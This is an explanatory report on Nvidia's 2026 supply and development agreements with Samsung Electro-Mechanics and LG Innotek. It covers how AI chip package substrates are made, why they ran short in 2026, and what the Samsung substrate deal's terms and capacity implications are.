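# Nvidia's 2026 agreements with Samsung Electro-Mechanics and LG Innotek

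## What was announced and what the companies make

In October 2026, two South Korean electronic component makers announced closer ties with Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's processors for training and running AI models. On 20 October, at Nvidia's GTC developer conference in Berlin, LG Innotek showed cameras and a multi-sensor unit for robots. These devices pass their data through Nvidia technology. On 21 October, Samsung Electro-Mechanics and Nvidia announced a multiyear agreement under which the Korean company will supply package substrates, the small multilayer boards that sit under large chips, and Nvidia will help pay for the production lines.

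LG Innotek's display and Nvidia's substrate announcement happened on different days, although the summary of Lee's (2026) *Nvidia broadens ties with Korean component makers* puts both on Tuesday the 20th. 권 (2026), in iNews24's *엔비디아, 삼성전기 기판에 공동투자…LG이노텍과 '로봇 눈' 개발*, dates the display to the 20th and the substrate announcement to the 21st. *Samsung and NVIDIA Expand South Korean Substrate Output for AI Chips* (EconoTimes, 2026) also gives the 21st for Samsung Electro-Mechanics' own statement.

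### What Nvidia designs and what it leaves to suppliers

Nvidia designs chips, the servers and network switches around them, and much of the software that runs on them, but it owns no chip factory. NVIDIA (2025) lists its "reliance on third parties to manufacture, assemble, package and test" its products among the risks to its business. TSMC of Taiwan makes most of the silicon, specialist manufacturers supply the memory, and other contractors join the pieces together. One of these contractors, Amkor Technology, entered a $1.5 billion multiyear agreement with Nvidia in July 2026 to develop packaging and testing methods, according to Evertiq's *Nvidia, Amkor sign $1.5 billion chip packaging agreement* (2026).

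Nvidia also relies on several outside companies for substrates. In Berlin, it presented Samsung Electro-Mechanics alongside Ibiden of Japan and Unimicron of Taiwan. 권 reports that Nvidia intends to work with these and other suppliers to expand substrate capacity to 2.5 times its present level over three years.

### The two Korean companies

Samsung Electro-Mechanics mainly makes package substrates, camera modules and multilayer ceramic capacitors (MLCCs), which are tiny components that store charge and steady the voltage reaching a chip. In the first half of 2026 it produced 325,000 square metres of package substrate, out of a capacity of 366,000. In September it announced plans to spend 6.78 trillion won (about $5.1 billion) on further capacity. According to 권, 4.27 trillion won of this is for its plant in Sejong, in central South Korea, and 2.51 trillion is for its subsidiary in Vietnam.

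Samsung Electro-Mechanics already supplied AMD, Nvidia's main American rival in AI processors, with substrates for processors used in large data centres (TweakTown, *Samsung announces partnership with AMD to supply high-perf substrates*). On 19 October, two days before the Nvidia announcement, the company disclosed a contract worth 360.5 billion won ($271 million) for substrates that go under memory chips, but did not name the buyer (Jo, 2026, *Samsung Electro-Mechanics wins W360.5b memory substrate supply deal*). Tsai (2026), in *Samsung Electro-Mechanics extends long-term contracts to memory substrates, totaling KRW4.3T*, put the company's long-term contracts for capacitors and substrates at 4.3 trillion won, excluding any money from Nvidia. Nvidia was probably already a customer too. According to 권, the industry understood that Samsung Electro-Mechanics was supplying substrates for Nvidia's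 Groq 3, a chip for running language models, though the two companies had never made the relationship official.

LG Innotek makes most of its money from camera modules for smartphones, and Apple has long been its largest customer. It also makes sensing, connectivity and lighting parts for the car industry, according to Huang's (2026) post on Nvidia's blog, *NVIDIA and LG Group Build an AI Factory*. Robots are a newer line of business. LG says LG Innotek has an agreement to develop the vision module for Atlas, the humanoid robot made by the American company Boston Dynamics. In July 2026, LG Innotek began mass-producing camera modules for a North American robot customer at its factory in Paju, north of Seoul. It also makes semiconductor substrates, so the two Korean companies compete in both product types that made the news in October.

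Samsung Electro-Mechanics and LG Innotek are separate companies from Samsung Electronics and LG Electronics, which most people mean by "Samsung" and "LG". Samsung Electronics makes televisions, phones and home appliances. A company profile in an AMD release also lists memory chips and a foundry business, which manufactures chips to other companies' designs. LG Electronics makes appliances, televisions and vehicle systems, and reports more than 75,000 employees and 2025 revenue of over 89 trillion won. All four companies trade separately on the Korean stock market, and Samsung Electronics and LG Electronics have their own dealings with Nvidia. TweakTown and EconoTimes both referred to Samsung Electro-Mechanics as "Samsung" in their headlines.

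### From silicon chip to server

An AI accelerator is a processor built for training and running AI models. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, named for their original use in computer graphics) are the best-known kind. Each GPU starts as a pattern on a disc of silicon. A foundry forms billions of transistors on the disc, which is then sawn into individual chips.

A bare chip of this kind is of little use, because a large AI model consists of billions of numbers that have to reach the processor from memory very quickly. The packaging company therefore sets the processor next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on an interposer, a thin layer with very fine wiring that connects them. The short distance and the many wires make the transfer fast.

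The contacts on the underside of the interposer are still far too small and too close together for an ordinary circuit board, so a package substrate sits between the two. It has contacts on top that match the interposer and a grid of larger solder balls underneath that match the circuit board. Copper layers inside the substrate spread the connections out to the wider spacing, carrying signals in both directions and power up to the chips. Engineers call the type used for large processors a flip-chip ball grid array (FC-BGA), because the silicon lies face down and the solder balls form a grid.

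The finished package goes onto a circuit board, which goes into a server. Network switches connect the accelerators across the data centre so that thousands of them can work on one model. A switch also has a large chip that needs a package substrate, so the October agreement covers substrates for both accelerators and switches.

Samsung Electro-Mechanics supplies the substrate. The memory stacks a fraction of a millimetre above it may well come from Samsung Electronics. Samsung Electro-Mechanics also makes multilayer ceramic capacitors (MLCCs), which store small amounts of charge close to the accelerator because it draws current in sudden bursts. Some MLCCs sit on the circuit board, and substrate makers increasingly build others into the substrate itself. *Samsung Electro-Mechanics expands substrate, MLCC supply to Nvidia* (Nam, 2026) reported that Nvidia and Samsung Electro-Mechanics revised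 their agreement in November to include MLCCs.

An accelerator cannot leave the factory without a substrate, the comparatively modest part that carries its chips, no matter how much finished silicon and memory is available.

### From camera to motor

LG Innotek's products are for what the industry calls physical AI, meaning AI that senses and acts in the physical world, as in robots and self-driving cars. A humanoid robot, for example, can use a camera module to see a cup it is reaching for. The module's lens focuses light on an image sensor, which converts the light into numbers. In Berlin, LG Innotek showed a 3-megapixel camera module for this purpose and what it calls a multimodal vision system, which combines several cameras with radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light).

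The stream of numbers then goes to the robot's onboard computer. Both LG Innotek products use Holoscan Sensor Bridge, Nvidia's technology for sending sensor data over a network directly into a GPU's memory. In many robots, Nvidia also makes the onboard computer. It sells one, Jetson Thor, designed with humanoid robots in mind. An AI model on the onboard computer locates the cup and determines how the arm should move. The computer then sends commands to the actuators, the motor-and-gear units that turn the robot's joints. The arm moves, the cameras record its new position, and the cycle repeats many times a second.

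LG Innotek's parts come at the start of that cycle, where any delay holds up every later step. The motors are a separate business. Money Today (2026) lists actuators, batteries and sensors among the parts that various LG companies are to contribute to the group's work with Nvidia. However, LG Innotek wants to move closer to motors and plans to extend its work with Nvidia to robotic hands. In a statement published by LG when the company announced a partnership with the Japanese component maker TDK, LG Innotek's chief executive, Moon Hyuksoo, spoke of strengthening the technologies behind "robots' vision and hands".

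### A supply agreement and a product collaboration

The two announcements came a day apart but differ in kind. Under the substrate agreement, Nvidia will buy substrates from Samsung Electro-Mechanics from 2026 onwards, and the Korean company will set up dedicated production lines in Sejong and Busan. The two will fund the new capacity jointly, although Evertiq's *Nvidia and Samsung Electro-Mechanics co-invest in ABF substrate capacity* (2026) notes that neither has said how much it is investing or how they will divide the cost.

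LG Innotek (2026) announced joint development with Nvidia, describing itself in a statement of 22 October as "collaborating with NVIDIA to build sensing solution for physical AI and robotics". *LG이노텍, 엔비디아와 로봇용 센싱 솔루션 개발…내년 차세대 기술 공개* (권, 2026) quotes an LG Innotek official who expected the work to bring the company into contact with more of the businesses that use Nvidia's platform, and so create more chances to supply them. EconoTimes' *LG Innotek Plans to Expand NVIDIA Work Into Humanoid Robot Sensing* (2026) adds that LG disclosed no customer commitments, order volumes, prices or contract value. None of these accounts mentions a purchase by Nvidia. LG Innotek plans to demonstrate sensors that work with Nvidia's next generation of robot computers at the CES electronics show and at GTC in 2027.

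Lee writes that Nvidia is strengthening its supply chain through both companies. This is true of the substrates, but Lee claims more about the cameras than LG Innotek itself does. A robot maker that wants to use an Nvidia computer needs sensors that connect to it easily, so Nvidia gains from having many companies offer them, even if it never buys a camera itself. STMicroelectronics, the European chipmaker, and the camera company Leopard Imaging have introduced a vision module for humanoid robots that also connects to Nvidia's Jetson computers through Holoscan Sensor Bridge.

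### Nvidia's earlier ties with Korea

Nvidia's dealings with Korean companies began with memory chips. Its first graphics card, the NV1, used Samsung memory in 1995, and NVIDIA describes Samsung Electronics as a key supply partner for HBM3E and HBM4, two recent generations of high-bandwidth memory. In October 2025 Samsung Electronics planned an "AI factory", Nvidia's term for a data centre devoted to AI, with more than 50,000 Nvidia GPUs. Plans across the Korean government and industry totalled over 260,000 GPUs, with SK Group, Hyundai Motor Group and Naver Cloud as the other large buyers (NVIDIA, 2025). On 7 June 2026 Nvidia announced a multiyear agreement with the memory maker SK hynix to develop new memory and expand its supply (NVIDIA, 2026). The same day it announced a partnership with LG Group covering an AI factory, self-driving technology, data-centre cooling and robots. Huang gave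 the LG companies separate roles. LG Electronics was developing household robots with Nvidia's simulation software, while LG Innotek planned to provide robot components, including sensors, that suit Nvidia's GPUs. *LG to unveil Nvidia-powered humanoid robot in Q1 next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that LG's chairman and Nvidia's chief executive signed a memorandum in August extending the partnership, and that LG said it would unveil a humanoid robot based on Nvidia's GR00T robot model in the first quarter of 2027. LG Innotek therefore came to Berlin with products that fitted a plan announced four months earlier. Samsung Electro-Mechanics had no similar public history with Nvidia, and first appeared as an official supplier of Nvidia's package substrates in the October agreement.

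## How AI chip substrates are made and why they ran short

The package substrates that Samsung Electro-Mechanics will supply to Nvidia are printed circuit boards with far finer wiring than the board inside a television. A manufacturer makes many substrates side by side on one large panel, adding the wiring a layer at a time, and cuts the panel up near the end of the process.

### From core to finished board

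A substrate starts as a core, a stiff sheet of resin-soaked glass cloth with copper foil on both faces. The manufacturer drills holes through the core and plates their walls with copper so that current can pass between the faces. It then etches the foil into a first pattern of wires.

To insulate the next layer of wires from what lies beneath, machines press a thin resin film onto both faces under vacuum and heat, and an oven hardens it. For large processors the film is almost always Ajinomoto Build-up Film (ABF), which the Japanese food company Ajinomoto launched in 1999. TrendForce's *Ajinomoto Boosts Chip Materials Business With ¥1.2B Land Buy for 2032 Plant* (2026) puts the company's share of the world market above 95%. ABF contains no glass fibre, so a laser can burn a small, clean hole through it more easily than through glass cloth.

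Next, a laser drills holes called microvias through the film to copper pads in the layer below. A chemical bath then removes the burnt residue and roughens the surface so that copper will stick to it.

To form the wiring, the manufacturer uses another bath to deposit a very thin layer of copper over the whole surface, including the insides of the holes. It covers this layer with a light-sensitive coating, exposes the wiring pattern onto it, and washes the coating away wherever a wire should run. An electric current then builds up copper in the open channels and fills the holes. Finally, the manufacturer strips off the remaining coating and etches away the thin copper between the wires. This method, called the semi-additive process, produces narrower lines than etching them out of a full sheet would, because it puts thick copper only where a wire belongs.

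The manufacturer then lays a new sheet of film over the finished wiring and repeats the cycle. It works on both faces of the core at once, so a substrate with ten layers on each side needs ten cycles.

After adding the last layer, manufacturers coat both faces with solder mask, a protective lacquer that leaves only the contacts exposed. They add a thin metal finish to keep the contacts from tarnishing and put small bumps of solder on the side that will face the chips. Saws cut the panel into separate substrates, and probes check each one for broken connections and short circuits. Manufacturers also inspect each layer of wiring before covering it with the next sheet of film, because buried wires are hard to repair.

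### How large and how fine

Makers publish few exact specifications for the substrates under particular accelerators. A personal essay by manishklach gives line and gap widths of 2 to 5 micrometres for the most advanced ABF substrates, compared with roughly 70 micrometres for a human hair. The lower figure probably describes the finest wiring a leading maker can produce, rather than the ordinary wiring across a board. The essay describes typical high-end substrates as having 12 to 18 build-up layers and measuring 80 by 80 mm. Counterpoint Research's *From T Glass Crisis Capacity Erosion The Multi Year Substrate Shortage* describes specifications moving beyond 100 by 100 mm, with layer counts from over 20 to over 40.

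Substrates are growing because they have to carry more chips. Shinko Electric Industries (2026), a Japanese substrate maker, shows this with a sequence of packages that starts with a single processor and four stacks of high-bandwidth memory, moves to one processor with six stacks, and ends with several smaller processor chips working together with eight stacks. The chips have to sit close together, so the package gets wider. It also gets more layers, since more chips need more connections and more power.

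Counterpoint estimates that one advanced AI chip uses about ten times as much ABF as a conventional PC chip. Ajinomoto figures relayed in *ABF(味之素積層膜)*, from the market-research seller GII, account for a difference of that size. A high-performance substrate has 18 layers of film, compared with 6 in a PC substrate, and 3.5 times the area, so it uses 10.5 times as much film.

According to Edaily, a Korean business news service, chips such as Nvidia's Feynman, due in 2028, should need three to five times the substrate area of products released in 2026. Demand for substrates could therefore keep rising even if companies sold fewer AI servers than the market expects.

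### What size does to output

A larger substrate takes up more of the panel, and a substrate with more layers is more likely to have a defect. An illustrative example shows how the two effects combine, ignoring the margins a real panel needs at its edges.

A panel of 510 by 515 mm holds 81 substrates measuring 55 mm on each side, in nine rows of nine, but only 25 measuring 100 mm. If each layer succeeds 99% of the time and one bad layer ruins the substrate, about 90% of ten-layer substrates are good (0.99 to the power of ten), compared with about 82% of twenty-layer ones. A panel would therefore yield about 73 good small substrates with ten layers each, or about 20 good large ones with twenty.

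Most of that fall comes from the larger size of the substrates rather than the extra defects. A twenty-layer panel also occupies the laminating, drilling and plating machines for twice as many cycles, so the strain on the factory is greater than the number per panel shows. If those machines limit output, the machine time that produced 73 good small substrates now produces about 10 good large ones.

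Assuming 99% for both sizes also overstates the yield of the large substrate. Dust and similar random defects are more likely to hit a larger area, and a 100 mm square has 3.3 times the area of a 55 mm square. If failures rose in proportion to area, each layer of the large substrate would succeed about 96.7% of the time, and all twenty would succeed about 51% of the time. The panel would then give about 13 good substrates instead of 20.

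Manufacturers don't disclose their actual yields. Counterpoint writes that many AI-grade substrates are defective, so actual supply is probably below nominal capacity. Components inside the board, such as capacitors, add to the risk because one faulty component means scrapping the entire package.

### Why large packages bend

Nearly all materials expand when heated, but by different amounts. *The ABF Substrate Bottleneck*, from the venture capital firm Wing, puts the expansion of ABF at about 30 parts per million per degree Celsius and that of silicon at about 2.6. Soldering requires heating in an oven. If the temperature rose by 200 degrees, a loose strip of ABF film 100 mm long would grow by about 0.6 mm, and the same length of silicon by only about 0.05 mm.

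In a real substrate, copper and the glass-cloth core restrain the film, so the whole board expands much less than the film would alone, though still more than silicon. The solder between the chip and substrate hardens while both are hot. As they cool, the substrate shrinks more than the chip attached to it, and the package bends. Wing compares the resulting shape to a potato chip.

Wider substrates bow more, even when the materials and curvature are the same. If a substrate of width L curves evenly with radius R, its middle sits above or below its edges by about L²/(8R), so going from 55 mm to 100 mm multiplies the height of the bow by 3.3. The solder balls on the underside all have to touch a flat circuit board at the same time, so a bowed package can leave some joints open and squash others into their neighbours.

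Wing estimates that ordinary substrates deform too much once they reach about 120 by 120 mm, which is only slightly larger than the 100 mm packages Counterpoint describes. This is a rule of thumb, since the actual limit depends on the chips, the core and the copper layout.

To keep a package flat, manufacturers build the same number of layers on both faces of the core, so the film pulls about equally on each side. They also spread the copper evenly and can make the core thicker. Packaging companies often glue a metal frame around the edge.

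For demanding substrates, manufacturers use cloth made from T-glass, a glass fibre with a high silica content that expands less than the ordinary kind. Wccftech's *A Key Component For Smartphone SoCs Now Faces Prolonged "Double-Digit Percentage Shortage"* lists better thermal stability and a flatter surface for fine wiring among its benefits. T-glass is used in the stiff sheet in the middle of the substrate, and it became one of the main shortages of 2026.

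### What glass cores might change

Several companies want to replace the cloth-and-resin core with a solid sheet of glass. Shinko says glass is stiff, keeps its dimensions, warps little and has an expansion rate that the maker can adjust. Wing puts that rate at 3 to 9 parts per million per degree, which is much closer to silicon's than ABF's is. Copper-filled holes through the glass would carry the current, and its flatter surface would help manufacturers print finer wiring.

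A glass core replaces the glass cloth, but the wiring layers above and below it still need insulation between them. A change of core therefore does not support Wing's further claim that glass, once qualified in volume, would displace ABF as the insulator. Digital Today's *Ajinomoto plans major capacity expansion as demand surges for ABF material* cites the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo, who expects that glass would probably work alongside ABF even if it entered chip packaging by 2028.

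Glass could not relieve the 2026 shortage. According to Wing, it requires new equipment and a long series of qualification tests, and nobody has shown mass production below $500 a substrate. SEMI, the chip equipment industry's association, forecast that glass cores would grow 67.2% a year from 2028 to 2040, averaged over three scenarios. From a small base, even that rate adds little volume in the early years.

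### Demand outran the factories

By mid-2026, makers of ABF substrates could not meet their orders. In July, *AI demand pushes global ABF substrate market into shortage* (Wang, 2026), published in the Taiwanese trade newspaper DIGITIMES, reported that demand was rising at once for GPUs, CPUs (the general-purpose processors in every server) and ASICs (chips designed for one kind of task). *Global ABF substrate gap widens amid AI packaging demand* (Lin, 2026) attributed the shortage partly to Nvidia's Rubin accelerators and the ASICs that cloud companies design for themselves. Network chips draw on the same supply.

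Circuits Assembly's *TechSearch warns of substrate shortage by 2029* reported that the research firm TechSearch International expected tight supply from 2028 and an outright shortage from 2029, but AI demand brought the shortage forward by about three years.

Only a handful of companies make these substrates at the highest grade, including Ibiden and Shinko in Japan, Unimicron, Kinsus and Nan Ya PCB in Taiwan, Samsung Electro-Mechanics in South Korea, and AT&S in Austria. Before a newcomer can sell substrates, chip designers must test them with their own chips through repeated heating and cooling. I-Connect007, an electronics trade publication, lists this customer qualification, yields and materials among the limits on expansion. It adds that larger sizes and more layers lengthen the production cycle, so even existing lines produce fewer substrates than before.

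Adding substrate capacity takes years. In December 2024 Ibiden's chief executive, Koji Kawashima, told an interviewer that customers were buying all the AI substrates the company had. Taipei Times (2024) reported that Ibiden planned to open a new factory in Gifu Prefecture at a quarter of capacity in late 2025 and reach half by March 2026. Kawashima said customers were already asking about the next expansion. In October 2026 Ibiden announced a further 151 billion yen of investment, but *Ibiden expands AI packaging substrate capacity for Intel from 2029* (Chiang, 2026) reports that this will add capacity only from 2029.

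The expansions that Nvidia supports elsewhere will come somewhat sooner. According to 张's *英伟达与供应链伙伴扩大产能，未来三年基板产能计划提升至2.5倍*, Unimicron's first new capacity is due in the second quarter of 2027 and Ibiden's in the first quarter of 2028. Goldman Sachs equity research from July 2026 forecast few additions anywhere in the industry before the second half of 2027. Manufacturers also had reason to be cautious, since their previous boom had ended in a glut.

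### Was the film or the glass cloth the limit?

Ajinomoto makes nearly all the world's ABF, so the film looks like the obvious weak point in the supply of substrates. Edaily describes it that way and reports that the company will not start building its third ABF plant until 2028 or open it until 2032.

Those dates overstate the problem, because Ajinomoto can produce more without the new plant. According to Quartr's *Ajinomoto (2802) Investor update summary* (2026), Ajinomoto's plant in Gunma began operating in 2025 and will expand in stages until 2030, and the company can raise current production by moving from one shift to several. Digital Today reports that Ajinomoto's chief executive, Shigeo Nakamura, said in June 2026 that the company expected to meet demand until 2030 but was less certain about later years. The company thinks substrate capacity is more likely to be the bottleneck. Nakamura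 has an interest in reassuring customers, who might otherwise look for another film. But the company's ability to add shifts makes his claim plausible, so the film probably did not limit output in 2026.

The evidence on glass cloth suggests the opposite. In November 2025, Taiwanese substrate makers expected T-glass supplies to fall 10 to 20% short in 2026, according to Wang's *IC substrate shortage to persist in 2026*. Lin quotes Chiu Shih-fang of the Taiwan Institute of Economic Research, who said in June that supplies of high-end cloth had been tight since the second half of 2025 and were unlikely to ease much before the end of the year. In April, TrendForce's *Glass Fiber Cloth* (2026) had forecast no relief until mid-2027. Goldman Sachs also estimated a double-digit shortage of T-glass, according to Wccftech, and found that ABF substrates had taken up most of the supply. Makers of other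 chip packages, including those for smartphones, had to compete for the rest.

Lin writes that only a few American and Japanese companies make suitable cloth. Borecraft, in the 2026 blog post *The AI bottleneck is spreading from chips to substrates, glass, and power*, describes Nittobo of Japan as effectively the only source of T-glass, and expects it to add capacity at the end of 2026 and ship from that capacity in 2027. If that timetable is right, it fits TrendForce's date for the shortage to ease.

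By September the main bottleneck may have been shifting from materials to the machinery used to make substrates, which Wu (2026) identified as the tightest point in *AI chip upgrades shift substrate supply bottleneck from upstream materials to equipment*. This would be a natural result of the expansions, as every maker in the industry ordered laminating, drilling and plating machines at about the same time. If equipment is the bottleneck, more glass cloth in 2027 would not end the shortage by itself.

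### How far ahead customers booked

Customers responded by reserving capacity earlier and for longer. In November 2025, *Semco's 2026 ABF capacity is fully booked* (Chen and Hsiao) reported that large technology companies had taken nearly all of Samsung Electro-Mechanics' 2026 output. *AMD opens EFB front beyond CoWoS, putting Taiwan substrate trio in play* (Wang, 2026) reported that by June 2026 substrate makers could see orders two to three years ahead, and the three leading Taiwanese companies had restarted their expansion plans.

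In August, Nvidia, AMD and the largest cloud companies were reserving capacity through 2028. *AI chip demand revives co-investment deals as ABF substrate capacity fills* (Wang, 2026) reports that they were also pressing suppliers to start planning for 2029 and 2030. Customers without a reservation had to wait, and Lin cites industry estimates of more than 30 weeks between order and delivery.

Sources agree less on how much demand went unmet. Counterpoint estimated a gap of 20% before new factories open. BestPCBs' *ABF Substrate Shortage in 2026*, a circuit-board vendor's article, breaks Counterpoint's estimate down into about 10% in the second half of 2026 and 20% in 2027. Lin's article cites unnamed industry sources for both a gap of 8% in 2026 that grows to 22% by 2030 and a current gap of around 20%. These two estimates may cover different grades of substrate or be based on different measures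 of demand. BestPCBs stresses that the shortage was concentrated in large substrates with many layers, so an average across all ABF substrates would be lower than a figure for AI accelerators alone.

Predictions of when the supply gap will close also vary. Wccftech's *MSG Maker, Ajinomoto, To Raise Prices By 30%* predicted that it would last until the end of 2027, while Wang's July article expected the pressure to continue through 2028. Goldman Sachs expected the gap to keep widening in the coming years. All these forecasts depend on AI spending staying near its current pace and on the new lines opening on time.

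### Prices

Substrate prices rose through the year. Unimicron raised its prices in February 2026, according to Wang and Kuo in *Fiberglass shortage persists in 2026, Unimicron increases substrate price*. Counterpoint expected suppliers to raise prices by 3 to 5% a quarter in the first half of the year to cover higher costs. In April, t.media reported increases of 5 to 7% a quarter, which would compound to between 22 and 31% over a year.

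Wccftech reported rises of 5 to 10% in contract prices for substrates for the second half of 2026. Spot prices, which buyers without a long-term contract pay, had risen by more than 30%. By then, a contract spared buyers much of the price increase and guaranteed them a supply of substrates.

These increases started from a low level. *ChipBook May 26 Edition 1* (2026), by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, found that Taiwanese substrate prices were still well below their peak in the 2022 shortage. SemiAnalysis took this as a sign that prices had further to rise. The gap also suggests that substrates limited the supply of AI chips in 2026 without yet reaching record prices.

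Accounts of the film's price conflict. In May 2026, DIGITIMES's *Ajinomoto raises ABF substrate film prices 30%* reported that Ajinomoto had told substrate makers to expect a 30% increase from the third quarter. Wccftech treated the increase as a market rumour. A month later, Nakamura said that Ajinomoto preferred expansion to higher prices, and that raising prices merely because other materials cost more could damage its relations with customers. That statement is hard to reconcile with a general increase of 30%, although Nakamura left room for higher prices on more advanced grades of film.

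For a company that sells AI accelerators, a substrate shortage is a much bigger problem than higher substrate prices. In September, the chip designer Broadcom named substrates, advanced silicon and memory as things that determine when new computing capacity arrives, according to All About Industries' *Advanced Packaging*. Counterpoint advised AI companies to secure capacity for several years and to subsidise their suppliers, partly because this would give them priority for scarce T-glass.

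## The October 2026 substrate agreement with Samsung Electro-Mechanics

On 21 October 2026, Nvidia announced plans to expand capacity with six suppliers, including Samsung Electro-Mechanics, according to dpa-AFX's *NVIDIA To Expand Global Manufacturing Capacity To Meet AI Demand* (2026). Under its agreement with Nvidia, Samsung Electro-Mechanics gets help paying for production lines that make substrates only for Nvidia's products.

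### The terms

The agreement covers substrates for network switches and for what the companies call compute chipsets, the processors that do the AI calculations. The dedicated lines will be in Sejong and Busan, South Korea. According to *英伟达携手六大供应链伙伴扩产* (杨, 2026), Nvidia's support covers both upgrades to the existing plants there and new construction.

Deliveries start in 2026 and continue for several years. Samsung Electro-Mechanics expects the volume it supplies to Nvidia to grow at an average double-digit annual rate from 2026. It also expects Nvidia's allocation to take up a substantial share of its yearly package substrate capacity by 2028. Neither company has published a minimum quantity that Nvidia must buy.

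The growth forecast is very loose: supplies in 2028 would be 1.21 times their 2026 level at 10% a year, and nearly four times at 99%. The forecast that Nvidia will take a "substantial share" of capacity in 2028 narrows the range a little. If that share is 20% and volume can at most quadruple in two years, Nvidia must already be taking the equivalent of at least 5% in 2026. If growth is 30% a year, the 2026 figure must be about 12%. So either Nvidia's orders in 2026 are fairly large, or they will grow faster than the forecast suggests. 권 allows for faster growth, giving the forecast as double digits "or more". The 2026 figure could also be low if deliveries begin late in the year.

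The companies did not disclose the size of their investments, the price of the substrates, the number Nvidia will buy, or the agreement's end date. EconoTimes points out that Samsung Electro-Mechanics gave no exact figure for the 2028 share. The company sometimes publishes such numbers, as it did for the memory-substrate contract that Jo reported.

The form of Nvidia's contribution is also unclear. 杨 reports that Nvidia is giving Ibiden a capacity-reservation prepayment, which is money paid in advance for a supplier to build capacity and reserve it for the customer. 杨 also mentions a capacity-reservation agreement for Unimicron, but uses neither term for Samsung Electro-Mechanics, so "joint funding" could mean an advance that Nvidia recovers through later purchases, a payment it never recovers, or machines that it buys and places in the Korean factories. These would have quite different effects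 on Samsung Electro-Mechanics' accounts and on its losses if orders fell.

### The reported 3.7 trillion won

The press reported a figure for the investment the day after the announcement. KSL's *Samsung Electro-Mechanics gets $2.8 billion chip investment from Tesla, Nvidia, report says* (2026), a Reuters story, cites a report in the Maeil Business Newspaper, a Korean daily. Maeil's industry sources said Nvidia would invest 2.6 trillion won (nearly $2 billion) and the carmaker Tesla 1.1 trillion won in substrate lines at Sejong, a total of 3.7 trillion won.

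The companies have not confirmed the amount for the project or Tesla's part in it, according to EconoTimes. CNA also took the figure from Maeil, so it still depends on one newspaper's unnamed sources. Maeil described lines in Sejong, while the official announcements name both Sejong and Busan.

Samsung Electro-Mechanics confirmed part of this a week later, on its 28 October earnings call. Kim Pan-bae, a vice-president in the substrate division, said that major technology customers had agreed to large-scale support for the company's investment costs and had signed long-term supply contracts. 황 (2026), in *삼성전기 "내년 MLCC 매출 절반 이상 LTA로" [컨콜종합]*, reports that Kim spoke of customers in the plural, which makes it likely that someone besides Nvidia is paying. Kim named no customer and gave no amount, so Tesla's role and the 3.7 trillion won remain unconfirmed.

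### From reported to official supplier

Samsung Electro-Mechanics probably had other work for Nvidia before October besides the reported substrates for Groq 3. Wang reported in *Samsung Electro-Mechanics poised to enter Nvidia NVSwitch substrate supply chain* that the company had won its first supply role with Nvidia, for FC-BGA substrates used with NVSwitch, the chip that lets Nvidia's GPUs exchange data at high speed.

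These two earlier products correspond to the two groups in the October agreement, processors and switches, so the agreement looks like an expansion of existing work. A chip designer normally tests a new supplier's substrates at length, but if the reports about Groq 3 and NVSwitch are right, Nvidia had already approved some of Samsung Electro-Mechanics' products. That would explain how deliveries could start in the year of the announcement.

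The agreement increased Nvidia's commitment to Samsung Electro-Mechanics. Nvidia publicly named the company as a supplier for the first time, agreed to help pay for its factories, and made plans with it that reach to at least 2028. In a statement that Lee quotes, Debora Shoquist, Nvidia's head of operations, said the work "broadens our network of substrate partners and adds manufacturing capacity". Having another supplier in another country also reduces the damage to Nvidia if a factory elsewhere has trouble.

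Samsung Electro-Mechanics was already supplying substrates for AI accelerators and server processors before the October agreement, although it presented the agreement as its entry into the high-end market for AI substrates, according to Evertiq. In its second-quarter results, published in July, Samsung Electro-Mechanics (2026) attributed growth partly to "continued supply" of these substrates to large technology companies. But it was not yet an acknowledged supplier to Nvidia, the largest buyer.

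It is less clear which Nvidia chips the substrates will go under. "Compute chipsets" could mean the main data-centre GPUs, the server processors, or more of the Groq chips. Substrates for the main GPUs would be worth more, because Nvidia sells so many of these chips and they need some of the largest substrates. The October announcement did not name a product, but Nam mentions next-generation GPUs in connection with the enlarged November agreement.

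### How much the existing lines can supply

In its October statement, Nvidia said that Samsung Electro-Mechanics would provide capacity immediately from its existing Korean lines, as both 杨 and 张 report. The factory figures suggest that those lines had little spare capacity.

Samsung Electro-Mechanics produced 325,000 square metres in the first half of 2026, or 89% of its capacity of 366,000, leaving 41,000 square metres unused. An immediate increase would have been much easier in 2025, when the company used 70% of its capacity. At that rate, about 110,000 square metres of the 2026 half-year capacity would have been unused.

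The figure of 41,000 square metres overstates what Nvidia could get, because factories stop machines for maintenance, change them over between products, and use some time for samples and trial runs. If the highest practical rate were 95%, Samsung Electro-Mechanics could have made only another 22,700 square metres in the half-year, or 7% more than it did. The 89% utilization rate is also an average for all its package substrates, including simpler ones for memory chips as well as those for large processors. According to 권, securities analysts put second-quarter utilization for FC-BGA substrates in the low 90s, so the lines that matter most to Nvidia were probably fuller than average.

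Even the small unused share of the factory's capacity could produce a useful number of substrates. The unused 41,000 square metres corresponds to about 156,000 panels of 510 by 515 mm. In the less favourable of the earlier illustrations, a panel yields 13 good substrates of 100 by 100 mm, so these panels would give about 2 million. The real number would be well below that, because some of the idle machines may be unable to make such fine wiring, and a substrate with many layers occupies the machines for longer than a simple one. But a few hundred thousand extra substrates would be enough to start deliveries.

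Samsung Electro-Mechanics could also free capacity for Nvidia by making fewer of its less profitable substrates. Nearly all of the 2026 output is booked in advance, so other customers would get less. Improving yields would affect them less, since a line that scraps fewer boards delivers more in the same time. Upgrades to existing equipment may raise yields. In its statement on the November agreement, NVIDIA (2026) mentions "improving production capabilities at existing factories" as well as adding capacity.

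Part of the "immediate" supply may be what Samsung Electro-Mechanics was already shipping for Groq 3 and the switches. In that case, the first deliveries under the agreement would add less to Nvidia's supply than the announcement implies. Neither company has said how much of the 2026 volume is new.

Kim said on the October call that new high-value products for AI data centres would enter mass production in stages from 2027 and make their main contribution to sales from 2028. Kim added that customers kept asking for more, and that even the expansion already under way would not satisfy them all.

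### The September expansion plan

A month before the Nvidia announcement, Samsung Electro-Mechanics committed to expanding its FC-BGA capacity in Sejong and Vietnam. The new Sejong line is due to start mass production in September 2028.

Samsung Electro-Mechanics' substrate division invested 540 billion won in the first nine months of 2026, according to figures from the company's regulatory filing reported in 황 (2026), *삼성전기, 반도체기판 영업이익 322% 급증⋯수익성 개선 가속*. The September plan, which the division will carry out, will cost 6.78 trillion won, more than twelve times as much. That is also nearly five times the whole company's operating profit for those nine months, which was 1.41 trillion won. The size of the plan helps explain why the company wanted its customers to share the cost, even though it will spread the spending over several years.

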